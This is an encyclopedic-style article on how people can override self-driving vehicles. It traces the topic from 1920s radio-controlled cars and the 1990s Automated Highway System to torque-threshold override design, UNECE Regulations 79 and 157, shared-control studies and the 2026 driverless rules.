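# Human Override in Self-Driving Vehicles and the Teamsters' Demand for a Driver in the Seat

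## Early automated vehicles and who could take control of them

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or bus that a computer can steer, brake and accelerate for some or all of a trip. Human override is an action by a person, such as pressing the brake or turning the wheel, that takes control from the computer. Designers of self-driving vehicles must decide whether a person can override the computer, how they can do it, and whether they must be aboard.

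In the United States this has become a labour dispute as well as an engineering problem. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, wants the law to require a trained person at the controls of automated commercial vehicles. The companies that build driverless vehicles want to remove the driver and eventually the steering wheel. Many lawmakers and carmakers take a position in between, that the computer may drive as long as a person can always override it.

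Engineers sort automated vehicles on a scale from 0 to 5 that SAE International, a standards body, first published in 2014. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, though the car may sound a warning or brake briefly in an emergency. At Level 1 the computer handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both while the person watches the road and supervises. A Level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions, and the person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs no person within its set conditions, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop (the "minimal risk condition") on its own. Level 5 would do the same on any road a person could drive. From Level 3 up, SAE calls the hardware and software an automated driving system. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace the idea of such levels to a German highway institute and call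 it a useful simplification.

The simplification leaves out two points that matter for override. First, a level describes the role the design gives the person, even if the person doesn't perform it. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver under SAE's definition. Second, a level doesn't determine who can take control. A Level 4 passenger, for example, may have less direct control than a driver who can press the brake. In SAE's table of roles, which the law firm Simmons & Simmons reprints in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the passenger may request that the system disengage, meaning that it switches from computer to human driving, and may then become the driver.

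A computer can drive a car only if it can move the controls. In an older car, the steering column turns the wheels and the brake pedal pushes fluid to the brakes. Drive-by-wire replaces or supplements these links with electronic commands to motors and valves. The driver's foot on the brake pedal may then be just another signal, and the circuit's designers decide whether it overrides the computer's.

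Some writers call override "pre-emption", meaning that the driver pre-empts the computer. This is unrelated to federal pre-emption, the legal rule that national law displaces state law. Federal pre-emption comes up in disputes over drivers because the federal and state governments regulate different aspects of driving. Under *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, the federal government regulates the design and performance of vehicles, while the states regulate human drivers and how vehicles operate. A state law that requires a driver inside an automated truck is close to the boundary between these responsibilities.

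### Radio cars, cruise control and the guide wire

In July 1925 a company called Houdina Radio Control ran a Chandler car through the streets of New York while an operator in a second car followed and worked its controls by radio. The Chandler narrowly missed several trucks and a milk wagon, then hit a sedan. It had no computer to override. A person was driving the whole time, only from the wrong car. (Two years later a story went round that somebody had been hiding inside it.)

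The designer Norman Bel Geddes built General Motors' Futurama exhibit, with its model of radio-controlled electric cars, for the 1939 World's Fair in New York. In his 1940 book *Magic Motorways*, he argued that people should have no part in driving, a change he forecast for 1960.

By 1960 drivers had cruise control, which the engineer Ralph Teetor had invented in the 1940s. It holds a set speed, and it gave ordinary motorists their first common override, since pressing the brake pedal cancels it. This is a very good design because drivers already press the brake when they want to slow down, so they do not need to find a switch. They also have little to take over, because they have been steering all along and only need to work the pedals again. Designers of far more ambitious systems kept using the brake pedal as their model, but their systems often gave drivers more to take over.

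Meanwhile, engineers tried putting the guidance into the road. In 1957 the electronics company RCA and the state of Nebraska fitted a 400-foot strip of public highway near Lincoln with buried circuits that could detect a car and guide it. General Motors supplied two cars with receivers, and with lights and sounds that simulated automatic steering and braking. In the 1960s, British government researchers ran a Citroën DS along a buried cable at 80 miles per hour. A car of this kind could follow its wire but could not detect a fallen branch, so it would seem to need a human ready to take over. General Motors nonetheless promoted its Firebird show cars with an electronic guide that would do the work on an automatic highway while the driver relaxed.

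### Navlab and VaMP

Cameras and faster computers moved the guidance into the vehicle, and a person now had to catch the computer's mistakes. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began its Navlab series of vehicles in 1984 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 1995 Navlab 5 crossed the country to San Diego on a trip the team called "No Hands Across America". The computer steered for 98.2% of the roughly 2,850 miles, and people steered for the other 50 or so. The researchers worked the throttle and brake the whole way, chiefly for safety, so the system would be classed as Level 1 today. Working the pedals would have made it hard for them to stop paying attention.

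Ernst Dickmanns, at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, gave the computer more control. His van VaMoRs reached about 60 miles per hour in the 1980s on roads without traffic. In its successor VaMP, a Mercedes sedan, the computer controlled the steering, throttle and brakes. On a motorway near Paris in 1994, VaMP changed lanes and passed other cars in normal traffic, but only after its safety driver, a trained person supervising at the controls, had approved each manoeuvre. The following year it drove from Munich to Denmark and back. The longest stretch without human intervention was 158 kilometres and the average was 9. At 130 kilometres per hour, 9 kilometres takes about four minutes, so the safety driver had to step in often, at places such as construction zones that the software had no model of.

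### The Automated Highway System and the closely spaced platoon

The designers of both projects could assume an expert at the wheel. The US Automated Highway System programme was meant to carry the general public, so its designers could not, and they had to debate human override on paper.

In 1991 Congress gave the US Department of Transportation until 1997 to get a fully automated road or test track running. The department's Federal Highway Administration spent $14.1 million on preliminary studies by 15 teams, which finished in 1994, according to its *Summary and Assessment of Findings* (1996). The aim was "hands off and feet off" travel, in which the driver would choose to enter an automated lane and the system would drive the car to the driver's exit. In late 1994 a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, took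 on building a prototype.

Much of the appeal of computer control was that it would fit more cars on a lane. Cars could travel in platoons, groups that follow one another a few metres apart at highway speed. In the consortium's best-known demonstration the gap was 21 feet, which a car at 60 miles per hour covers in less than a quarter of a second, faster than a driver can react. A person who braked hard inside a platoon, perhaps for no good reason, would therefore endanger the people behind, who could not save themselves. But locking the controls would mean asking the public to ride in a fast car a few metres from the next one with no way to intervene. The consortium left open whether drivers could override the system at any time, only under some conditions, or only in an emergency.

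In *Automated Check Out* (1995), a study for the Federal Highway Administration, the research contractor Calspan called the driver's role controversial and undecided. It assumed that drivers on the early system would stay awake, monitor it and be able to retake the wheel, since a driver might notice a fault that the computer had missed. Yet it also wrote that humans are "inherently bad at monitoring tasks" because they overlook critical signals and react to unimportant ones. Calspan kept the driver anyway because it doubted that designers could eliminate human error from an affordable system, and it expected automation to introduce new errors. Its case for a human backup rested on the immaturity of the machine rather than on any particular strength in the person. Calspan expected that case to lapse, and thought drivers on long trips might someday sleep safely.

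Even this override would take longer than overriding cruise control, which is instant, because the driver would first go through an "emergency check-out". The computer would confirm that the driver meant to take over and quickly test whether the driver was able to. Calspan conceded that in a bad enough failure, the system might have to accept less certainty about the driver because the alternative was worse.

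The Federal Highway Administration's check-out study also proposed a "panic button" for emergencies in which someone needs the car to stop but shouldn't take over the driving. For example, if a passenger had a heart attack in tightly packed traffic, the driver might be unable to get out of the lane by hand. Pressing the button would make the car drive itself to the roadside and park, and might also summon police and fire crews. Calspan suggested severe penalties for pressing it without cause.

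Engineers at Delco Electronics, another contractor, expected less of the driver. In the Federal Highway Administration's *AHS Roadway Operational Analysis* (1994), they reasoned that people in an automated lane would be unable to take evasive action in an emergency, so the system would have to act for them and the agency that ran the road would have to maintain it to the highest safety standards. They thought that giving drivers some duty to report and respond to emergencies would ease this burden. Their twelve-stage deployment plan began with automated minibuses in carpool lanes, each with a professional driver in position. Emergency return to manual control came at the third stage, private cars at the fourth, and platoons only at the eleventh. The plan put a trained driver in the seat while the technology was least proven. The Teamsters now ask for something close to this, but Delco's plan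 called for a professional driver only in the opening stage.

In *Major Failure Events of Automated Highway Systems*, Tsao, Plocher and colleagues (1997) examined three highway designs, one of them with platoons, assuming that one function failed at a time, such as lane tracking or control of the gap to the car ahead. For each failure, they described what might follow and how the system and the driver might respond. They deliberately stretched the limits of human ability to avoid ruling the driver out too early, and they assumed that the manual steering and brakes always worked. The study lists tasks a driver might be given but provides no evidence that anyone could do them. The simulator experiments behind the Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors In The Automated Highway System* (1995) tested what drivers could do.

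The programme's researchers also disagreed about whether the steering wheel should work during automated driving. The Federal Highway Administration's check-out study compared three ways to connect a car's controls. The first used a mechanical lock to join either the person's controls or the computer's to the wheels and brakes, but not both. The second kept both sets connected and used an electrical switch to select which one controlled the car. The third kept the manual controls active throughout, so that any input from the driver would override the computer. Calspan advised against the third option because a driver who accidentally bumped the wheel would interfere with the automation at speed.

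Levitan, Burrus and colleagues (1998), in *Preliminary Human Factors Guidelines for Automated Highway System Designers (Second Edition)*, kept the driver's controls active during automated driving for at least one kind of car. This "free agent" carries all its own equipment and shares every lane with ordinary traffic. Its driver could take over at any moment by turning the wheel or braking slightly. Either action switched off automatic steering and automatic speed control together, to avoid confusion about which was on, and left only the collision warning system active. The drawback, according to the guidelines, is that a driver who brakes unnecessarily while the car is already braking for an obstacle also takes over the steering.

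Under the guidelines, a driver in a platoon could choose where to get off but, at least on paper, had no way to take the wheel on the way there. A driver who wanted to leave early would request an immediate exit, confirm the request and pass a readiness test, and the car would then drive itself out of the automated lane.

### Handing control back at the exit

Every automated trip would end with a person driving again, so researchers gave routine handovers as much attention as emergencies. The Federal Highway Administration's check-out study set a rule that the computer must keep driving until the driver takes control through a definite action at the manual controls. Calspan's engineers compared this to taking over from cruise control and noted that it mattered for legal liability.

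The Calspan researchers also wanted each step of the handover to double as a test. The signal that the car was ready would appear in the driver's forward view, to bring the driver's eyes to the road. The driver might then press a button that matched the car's speed or a number on a sign ahead, to show that they understood the situation. They might finally put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal and make a small steering movement or tap the brake. The test would not check for alcohol, because Calspan did not think the system should enforce traffic law. It also had to be short. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels a quarter of a mile during a 15-second test and half a mile if the driver needs a second attempt, so the handover has to begin well before the exit.

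Levitan and colleagues turned this into a procedure for leaving the platoon lane. As the exit approaches, the computer tests the driver's readiness. If the driver passes, the car moves itself into a transition lane between the automated and ordinary lanes, and a display counts down the time left to grasp the steering wheel. Grasping it gives the driver control of steering, and a tap on the brake or accelerator then gives control of speed. The driver must leave the transition lane in time or face a penalty. If the driver fails the test or ignores the alert to take the wheel, the computer keeps control and drives the car to a "safe depository", where it parks and shuts off the engine. The designers thought this likely enough that they set the minimum fuel for entry partly to allow for the trip to the depository.

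The free agent had no depository to go to. If its stretch of equipped highway ended and the driver did not respond, it would turn on its flashers and stop in its lane. Going to a depository and stopping in the lane are both early versions of a minimal risk condition, but stopping in a live highway lane is plainly worse.

### San Diego, 1997

In August 1997, eight Buick LeSabres drove in a platoon, 21 feet apart, along seven and a half miles of Interstate 15 in San Diego in a public demonstration, according to a news release carried by ScienceBlog (1997). Radar kept the gap, magnets in the road marked the lane, and two computers in the trunk steered, braked and accelerated. The Independent's *Uncomfortable ride ahead for America's driverless car*, published the following year, reports ten cars as little as 12 feet apart, but the release is probably more reliable because it dates from the week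 of the event. A computer voice announced "Automated control on." The Independent's reporter wrote that, in theory, the computers would take over as the car entered the freeway and return control to the driver at the exit.

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated the alternative on the same carpool lanes with its own "free agent" cars, the kind that could mix with human drivers. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes a programme that ranged from lane-departure warnings to obstacle detection.

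The San Diego demonstration showed that computers could hold a platoon together, but not whether a member of the public could take back control of one of the Buicks after half an hour of doing nothing. The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) found that the organisers had designed the event more to display the technology than to assess it. The programme had ended by then, before anyone had to choose among the consortium's three answers for a real road. State and local officials had balked at the expense of lanes that only automated cars could use, and manufacturers and insurers had worried about who would pay after a crash. In December 1997 the Department of Transportation said it would withdraw its money and concentrate on driver assistance, where the person goes on driving. The 1998 report judged the programme's original mission overly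 optimistic and unachievable.

### The DARPA races

DARPA instead ran contests for vehicles with nobody aboard. No entry finished the first Grand Challenge, held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. In October 2005, five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car Stanley won the $2 million prize (DARPA, 2006).

The only remaining human control was an emergency stop, a button or radio command that halts the vehicle or cuts off the computer without anyone taking over the driving. The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* did not require teams to develop their own emergency stop or send a safety vehicle after their entry. DARPA oversaw every vehicle on the route, so the agency, rather than the builders, had final control.

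*Emergency stop system* (Nagle, 2003), an engineering note for the entrant Team Overbot, sets out what had to happen before the computer could operate the controls. The battery switch had to be on, three large stop buttons had to be released, and a selector had to be set to "computer" rather than "manual". Next, someone had to enable the radio stop. Only then could the computer close the last relay and light the lamp marked "AUTO". Unlike cruise control, which runs until a person cancels it, the computer could not take control until a person had cleared every safeguard.

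Some teams kept ordinary controls because a vehicle that a person can drive is easier to move and safer to test. Sandstorm, one of Carnegie Mellon's entries, ran the 2005 race with its steering wheel off. After the finish, the crew put the wheel back on and drove the vehicle to join the other finishers (Popular Science, *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa Grand Challenge*, 2005).

In the last race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, 11 finalists drove on a course of streets. A chase vehicle with an emergency stop control followed each robot, according to *The DARPA Urban Challenge*, the agency's own account. As in the Houdina demonstration 82 years earlier, a person in a following car had control over the car in front, but this time could only stop it. Google hired several veterans of these races, and when it began testing on public roads in 2009, it put people back behind the wheel.

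## How a person takes control from the vehicle's computer

A person behind the wheel of an automated car can help only if the car responds when they brake or steer. Suppose the driver grabs the wheel to avoid a ladder in the road while the computer is driving. The pull slightly twists a thin metal bar inside the steering column, and a sensor measures the twist as torque, or turning force, in newton metres (N·m). Software compares the reading with a threshold to distinguish a deliberate pull from a bump. If the pull counts as deliberate, a control unit stops sending the computer's steering commands to the motor on the column, and the driver steers the car. A chime sounds and a dashboard symbol changes to tell the driver that they are now driving. The computer stays off until the driver switches it on again.

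Otto, a San Francisco company that Uber bought in 2016, fitted a system of this kind to ordinary Volvo trucks. A drive-by-wire box turned the computer's output into signals for actuators attached to the truck's mechanical steering, throttle and brakes, according to MIT Technology Review. Anyone in the driver's seat could take over by tugging hard on the wheel or pumping the pedals hard. Two large red buttons in the cab cut off all self-driving activity. Greg Murphy, who had been a trucker for 40 years, sat at the controls during tests and pressed the buttons when he saw debris or construction. He kept his hands on the wheel throughout and found the work harder than normal driving.

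These controls were of little use to a driver who had left the seat. In October 2016 an Otto truck carried 2,000 cases of beer down a Colorado highway while its only driver sat in the sleeper berth. Otto estimated that a driver resting in the back could take up to 30 seconds to get fully oriented in the driver's seat. At 55 miles per hour, the truck covers nearly half a mile in that time. Otto's product manager, Eric Berdinis, told the magazine that the company would not ship until it was confident that no situation needed a human to take control immediately. A truck that met that condition would be close to Level 4, and its red buttons would matter much less than they did to Murphy.

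### Where the computer's commands stop

The part of the vehicle that cuts off the computer should be simpler than the computer and separate from it. Otherwise a fault in the driving software could also block the override.

Openpilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system that owners install in their own cars, is a good example because its developer, comma.ai, publishes the software's safety rules and code. The first rule is that the driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button. The second is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react, so the software limits what the actuators can do. A small safety program checks commands on their way to the car's own electronics and discards any that exceed the limits or arrive after the driver has braked. On many models, it also lowers the steering torque that the driving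 software can request as the driver pulls harder the other way.

Without the limits, the car could be in the next lane before the driver had moved to retake control. Comma.ai calculates that steering at the permitted maximum takes about 0.9 seconds to shift the car one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side. So if openpilot makes the worst steering error that its limits allow, the driver has less than a second before a wheel crosses the line. That is probably enough time only for a driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

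Dataspeed, a Michigan company, sells a drive-by-wire kit that lets a research team's computer drive certain Ford and Lincoln cars. In its published software, overriding any one control, such as the brake or the steering, ends computer control of all of them until someone enables it again. This rule is easy to understand, which suits a test car with a trained person in the seat. But the kit's command format also includes a setting to ignore driver overrides. Whether the kit responds to an override therefore depends on how a programmer has set it, which the person at the wheel can't see by looking at the pedals.

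### Telling a pull from a pothole

A torque sensor measures how hard the wheel is turning and gives no hint of why. Suppose that three things happen to a car on different days. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

The computer gives up the steering when the torque on the wheel exceeds a set level for a set time. The designer has to choose both values so that a driver's swerve triggers the handover but a pothole or a resting knee does not. For example, a pothole might cause a jolt that peaks at 6 N·m and lasts less than a tenth of a second, with the torque above 3 N·m for 0.05 seconds. A knee resting against the rim might add a steady 2 N·m. When the driver swerves round debris, the torque might climb by 20 N·m per second, reach 8 N·m after 0.4 seconds, hold for another 0.2 seconds and then drop.

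| Rule | Pothole spike | Resting knee | Real pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 N·m for 0.2 s | Ignored | Ignored | Detected after 0.35 s |
| Above 1.5 N·m for 0.2 s | Ignored | Accidental override | Detected after 0.28 s |
| Above 3 N·m for 0.03 s | Accidental override | Ignored | Detected after 0.18 s |
| Above 6.5 N·m for 0.5 s | Ignored | Ignored | Missed |

Halving the torque threshold detects the swerve slightly sooner, but it also lets a knee switch off the computer's steering. Shortening the required duration saves 0.17 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 5 metres, but it lets a pothole switch off the steering too. Under the strictest rule, neither a knee nor a pothole can switch it off, but the swerve can't either, because the torque stays above 6.5 N·m for less than 0.3 seconds. The driver would be pulling against a computer that was still steering.

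The rule that works in this example would fail in others. A driver who wants to edge away from a lorry might pull the wheel with only 2.5 N·m, while a heavier knee might push it with 4 N·m. No pair of thresholds can correctly separate the two, because the accidental push produces the larger reading. Designers therefore add other signals, such as sensors in the steering wheel rim that detect hands or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

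Which mistake is worse depends on what the driver is doing. At Level 2 an accidental override should only be a nuisance, because the driver is meant to be watching the road already. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, and an accidental override could leave nobody driving. Trained drivers can also make this mistake, as when a Waymo safety driver disengaged the system by accident.

### The 50-newton limit

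Governments agree on technical rules for vehicles in a forum run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE Regulation 79 covers steering, and Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves on motorways. These are the most detailed public rules on override, but they do not bind American trucks because the United States has not joined the agreement behind them.

Under paragraph 5.1.6 of Regulation 79, in the revision that UNECE (2019) published, a driver must be able to override any assisted steering function at any time by deliberate action. An older version that EUR-Lex carries gives the reason that the driver might need to avoid an unforeseen object in the road. The 2019 text also sets a number. The steering effort needed to override "shall not exceed 50 N", that is, 50 newtons. This limit appears in separate clauses for four functions:

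- brief corrective steering, for example to stop the car drifting out of its lane (5.1.6.1.3)
- emergency steering to avoid a collision (5.1.6.2.8)
- continuous lane keeping with hands on the wheel (5.6.2.1.3(a))
- lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator (5.6.4.3)

Fifty newtons is roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The clauses limit force, but the sensors measure torque, which is the force multiplied by the distance from the centre of the wheel. For a typical car steering wheel 38 centimetres across, the limit is 50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 N·m. A truck's steering wheel is larger, perhaps 45 centimetres across, so the same force gives about 11 N·m. All four rules in the table above would meet the limit, including the one that missed the swerve, because the clauses cap the force but not how long a driver must apply it.

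The 50-newton figure came partly from the industry. An early draft of the rules barred "excessive intervention" by the steering without defining it. OICA, which represents the world's carmakers, asked for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). It later ran a test with CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, and the *OICA-CLEPA bench study* reports that all participants found 50 newtons easy to handle. This is reasonable evidence that people are strong enough, but much weaker evidence that a startled driver would pull that hard, because the bench test did not involve traffic.

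Like openpilot, Regulation 79 also limits the sideways acceleration of lane keeping, and the maximum a manufacturer specifies for a car can't exceed 3 metres per second squared (5.6.2.1.3(b)). Its rules for a driver who lets go of the wheel are weaker than openpilot's. Under 5.6.2.2.5, the car must show a warning within 15 seconds, sound one within 30, and switch lane keeping off no later than 30 seconds after the sound begins. A car at 130 kilometres per hour could therefore travel about two kilometres with nobody holding the wheel before lane keeping switches off. An emergency sound then follows for at least five seconds or until the driver takes hold.

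A driver who overpowers the system's steering does not necessarily switch the system off. During an assisted lane change, the system may stay on standby as long as the driver has priority while overriding (5.6.4.3). To be sure the system is off, the driver has to use the off control, which must work at any time with a single action (5.6.4.2.4).

### Steering with and without a shaft

In most cars a steel shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the computer steers through a motor attached to the same mechanism. The driver's torque and the motor's torque add together, so if the driver pulls left harder than the motor pushes right, the car goes left. This works even if the software hasn't recognised the pull, which is a great advantage over any method that relies on a torque threshold. But it works only because the manufacturer has limited the motor. Power steering can easily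 be stronger than a person, particularly in a heavy truck, and even with a shaft, a driver couldn't overcome a motor several times as strong.

Steer-by-wire removes the shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels. A sensor measures the angle of the steering wheel, a computer reads it and a motor turns the front wheels. Another motor pushes back on the steering wheel so that it feels connected. A driver who pulls against automated steering is pulling against this feedback motor, and overpowering it does not turn the front wheels. The car changes direction only if the software accepts the driver's input in place of the computer's. The 50-newton limit still describes how hard the wheel is to turn, but the override depends entirely on software, sensors and electrical power. A red emergency cut-off button in a steer-by-wire truck must therefore disconnect the driving computer while leaving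 the steering powered, or turning the wheel would do nothing.

Regulation 79 treats the two designs differently. Power-assisted steering includes systems that a driver can still operate by muscle alone after a fault (2.5.1.1.2). In "full-power" steering, which includes steer-by-wire, all the force comes from an energy supply. Because muscle can't serve as the backup, the regulation requires electrical backups. If part of the control link fails, the car must still steer as well as an intact one (5.3.3.2). If the link loses its energy source, the car must still manage at least 24 figures of eight at 10 kilometres per hour, with loops 40 metres across (5.3.3.3). That is about six kilometres of continuous turning, or 36 minutes. These requirements cover failures of power and wiring, but the figure-of-eight test would not reveal a flaw in the logic that ranks the driver's input against the computer's.

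Regulators have been growing more comfortable with this design. In June 2025 the UNECE forum voted 35 to none to adopt a supplement on full-power systems such as steer-by-wire (UNECE, *UN R79*, 2025). In November 2025 New Zealand's transport agency specified that vehicles with steer-by-wire need no additional means of steering if they meet Regulation 79 or an older European directive (NZTA, *VIRM*, 2025).

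### What each control does in a Level 3 car

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour, and the version in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130.

Under Regulation 157, the brake pedal works differently than it does in cruise control. A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its control of speed (6.3.2), but the car keeps steering itself. Braking switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel (6.2.5.1(b)). Otherwise, braking starts a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume driving (6.3.4). In the 1998 guidelines by Levitan and colleagues, a light touch on the brake switched off the steering too, which is fine if the driver's hands are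 already on the wheel but would leave nobody steering if the driver were holding a newspaper.

A pull on the steering wheel overrides the steering once it passes a "reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override" (6.3.1), and it switches the whole system off if the driver is holding the wheel (6.2.5.1(a)). Paragraph 6.3.1 gives no figure in newtons. Instead, the manufacturer must specify a force and a duration, vary them with the driver's attentiveness, and justify them to the approval authority's testers. The driver counts as attentive if, for example, a camera confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors (6.3.1.1). Presumably a light pull is enough from a driver who is looking ahead, while someone looking at a screen has to pull harder. This is a sensible way to prevent a knee from overriding the steering by accident, but it makes the override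 depend on another sensor that can be wrong.

The accelerator has the least power of the driving controls to override the system. Pressing it "may" override the system's speed control, but only while the car still meets the regulation's other requirements (6.3.3). Pressing it also triggers a takeover request and, if the driver has a hand on the wheel, switches the system off. Caution is reasonable here because a driver can press the pedal by accident and speed up the car. A firm enough flick of the indicator also triggers a takeover request (6.3.5).

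The off button must stay visible while the system is driving (6.2.1). It must also be protected against accidental presses, for example by requiring a long press, a double press, or two inputs at once (6.2.4). The manufacturer must ensure that the driver is steering when the system turns off, for instance by putting the button on the steering wheel. The symbol for automated driving then disappears, and a sound usually plays (6.4.2.3).

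After an override, the car must not switch to a lesser form of automation that continuously steers or controls speed (6.2.6). Without this rule, a driver who had taken over might be wrong about whether the car was still keeping its lane. To re-engage the system, the driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over, and must switch it on deliberately. The system must also pass its self-check (6.2.3). If the car has stopped by itself because the driver never responded, the system stays locked until the next time the engine starts (5.5.5).

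A cut-off like Otto's bypasses most of this. It does not depend on software to interpret a pull correctly, so it should still work when the thresholds are wrong or a sensor has failed. But it disconnects the computer whether or not anyone is ready to take over, so a vehicle with nobody in the seat needs a stop that also applies the brakes.

Under Regulation 79, remote parking works in the opposite way. The driver stands outside the car, no more than six metres away, and holds down a control while the car parks itself. If the driver lets go, the car must stop immediately (5.6.1.2.3). The car moves at walking or jogging pace, so an immediate stop is almost always safe, but the same stop in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a crash.

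### The takeover request and its countdown

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must make one when it can't handle a situation, and it must keep driving while it waits (5.4.1, 5.4.3). It also makes one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second (6.1.2). If a camera or other sensor can't confirm that the driver is available, the car first gives a warning, then makes the request within 15 seconds (6.1.3.1).

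The request begins with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and the car's own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving (6.1.4). Within four seconds the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still (5.4.3.2, 6.4.1). The driver can end the request by taking hold of the wheel, if the system confirms that they are attentive (6.2.5.2). If the driver does nothing, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the request started (5.4.4.1). It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared (5.5.2). It may stop on the hard shoulder if it can change lanes to get there, and otherwise stops in its own lane. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop without waiting ten seconds (5.4.4.1.1).

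At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres during the ten-second countdown and another 160 or so while braking to a stop at the normal limit. If the computer knows that its permitted road is about to end, it must make the request early enough to come to a standstill first (5.4.2.1), which means at least half a kilometre ahead if the car keeps its speed. But the sensors of a car approved for 130 need a range of only 150 metres (7.1.1). If they detect a stationary car at that distance, the request starts then (5.4.2.2), and the car would reach the obstacle in just over four seconds, before the countdown is half over. The driver can't be relied on to prevent the collision in such a case, so 5.2.4 requires the car to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle in its lane. A ten-second countdown suits roadworks, fading lane markings and motorway exits. The takeover-time studies address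 whether ten seconds is enough for a person who has been watching a film.

### When the system may ignore the driver

The introduction to Regulation 157 states that the driver can override the system at any time, but the regulation's clauses set exceptions. Clause 6.3.6 allows the effect of the driver's input on any control to be "reduced or suppressed" if the system detects an imminent collision risk caused by that input. The regulation defines such a risk as a collision that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared (2.6). The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed (6.2.5.3). After a severe failure, manufacturers may use a different strategy, which they must declare and testers must assess (6.3.7).

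Provision 6.3.6 seems to be meant for cases such as a driver who wakes to a loud alarm and wrenches the wheel towards a lane with a motorcycle in it. Few people would want the car to turn. The designers of the 1990s platoons faced the same problem with needless braking.

The suppression depends on the computer being right about the collision. If the sensors detect a vehicle that isn't there, the car may resist a driver who steers into an empty lane to avoid real debris. The driver and the computer disagree most sharply when one of them has made a serious mistake, and in those cases the clause gives the computer priority. I expect the computer to be right more often than a person who has just woken up, but the regulation gives no figures for either.

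The car must record every time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input, along with each override and takeover request and the reason for it (8.2.1), so investigators can at least find out afterwards what happened. Timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, but the record must preserve the order of events that share a timestamp.

### Sharing the steering wheel

Engineers have also tried a gradual handover instead of an immediate switch, with the computer and the driver steering together for a few seconds. In haptic shared control, the computer applies a torque that the driver can feel through the steering wheel. The driver can follow it or resist it and steer elsewhere, and the computer reduces it as the driver readjusts to driving.

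*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a steering wheel that helps drivers take over. Twenty-six people tried it in a real sport utility vehicle, which drove itself along a test track at 36 kilometres per hour and then made a takeover request. The wheel guided the driver's hands until their control improved, then made only slight corrections. For comparison, each person also took over with an ordinary system whose steering torque faded out.

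The researchers timed each takeover from the request until the driver had first steadied the steering. This is stricter than the common measure, which ends when the driver starts to steer or brake. Takeovers averaged 4.4 seconds with the guiding wheel and about 8 seconds with the fade-out, both when staying in lane and when changing lanes. Steering also varied less from driver to driver with the guiding wheel. These gains are large, but the tests were slow and calm and included no emergencies.

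In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested shared control in a driving simulator with 32 people aged 22 to 34. Their system blended commands instead of pushing on the wheel, so after the takeover request the simulated car responded half to the person's steering and pedals and half to a recording of an experienced driver. The car in front braked as hard as it could, either at the moment of the request or one second later.

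On average, the blended system was safer. The shortest time to collision, meaning how soon the cars would have hit each other at their current speeds, was longer with blending in both situations. In the urgent one, it was more than 0.2 seconds longer for 26 of the 32 drivers. However, drivers generally braked later with blending, and several crashed in the urgent situation while it was on. The one driver who did clearly worse reported a much higher mental workload.

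Giving the person a fixed half share of control makes a weak override, because someone who brakes fully while the computer does not brake gets only half the braking. In a car with a steering shaft, the computer can avoid this by applying a torque to the wheel that the driver can overpower. Regulation 157 allows corrective steering to continue for a while after the system switches off and fade gradually, to accustom the driver to steering again (6.2.6).

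### The 2025 and 2026 changes

The rules above assume a driver in the seat, but the forum has now also written rules for vehicles that may not have one. In June 2026 it approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The countries concerned have six months to block it, according to the notice from the United Nations (2026). The UN received the draft on 28 July 2026, so that period can't end before late January 2027.

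Regulation 185 relies less on fixed pass marks than Regulation 79. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Regulation 185 puts more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road. This probably gives manufacturers more freedom over how an override works and makes the quality of the assessors more important. The drafters debated when a vehicle may disregard its controls, since UNECE's *ADS* (2025) lists a proposal to amend the provision on "suppression of controls".

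At the same June session, governments adopted 92 amendments to adapt existing regulations to automated vehicles, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The version of Regulation 79 submitted for that session, described in UNECE's *UN R79* (2026), extends the steering rules to these vehicles. From September 2027, countries would no longer have to accept new approvals under the older text.

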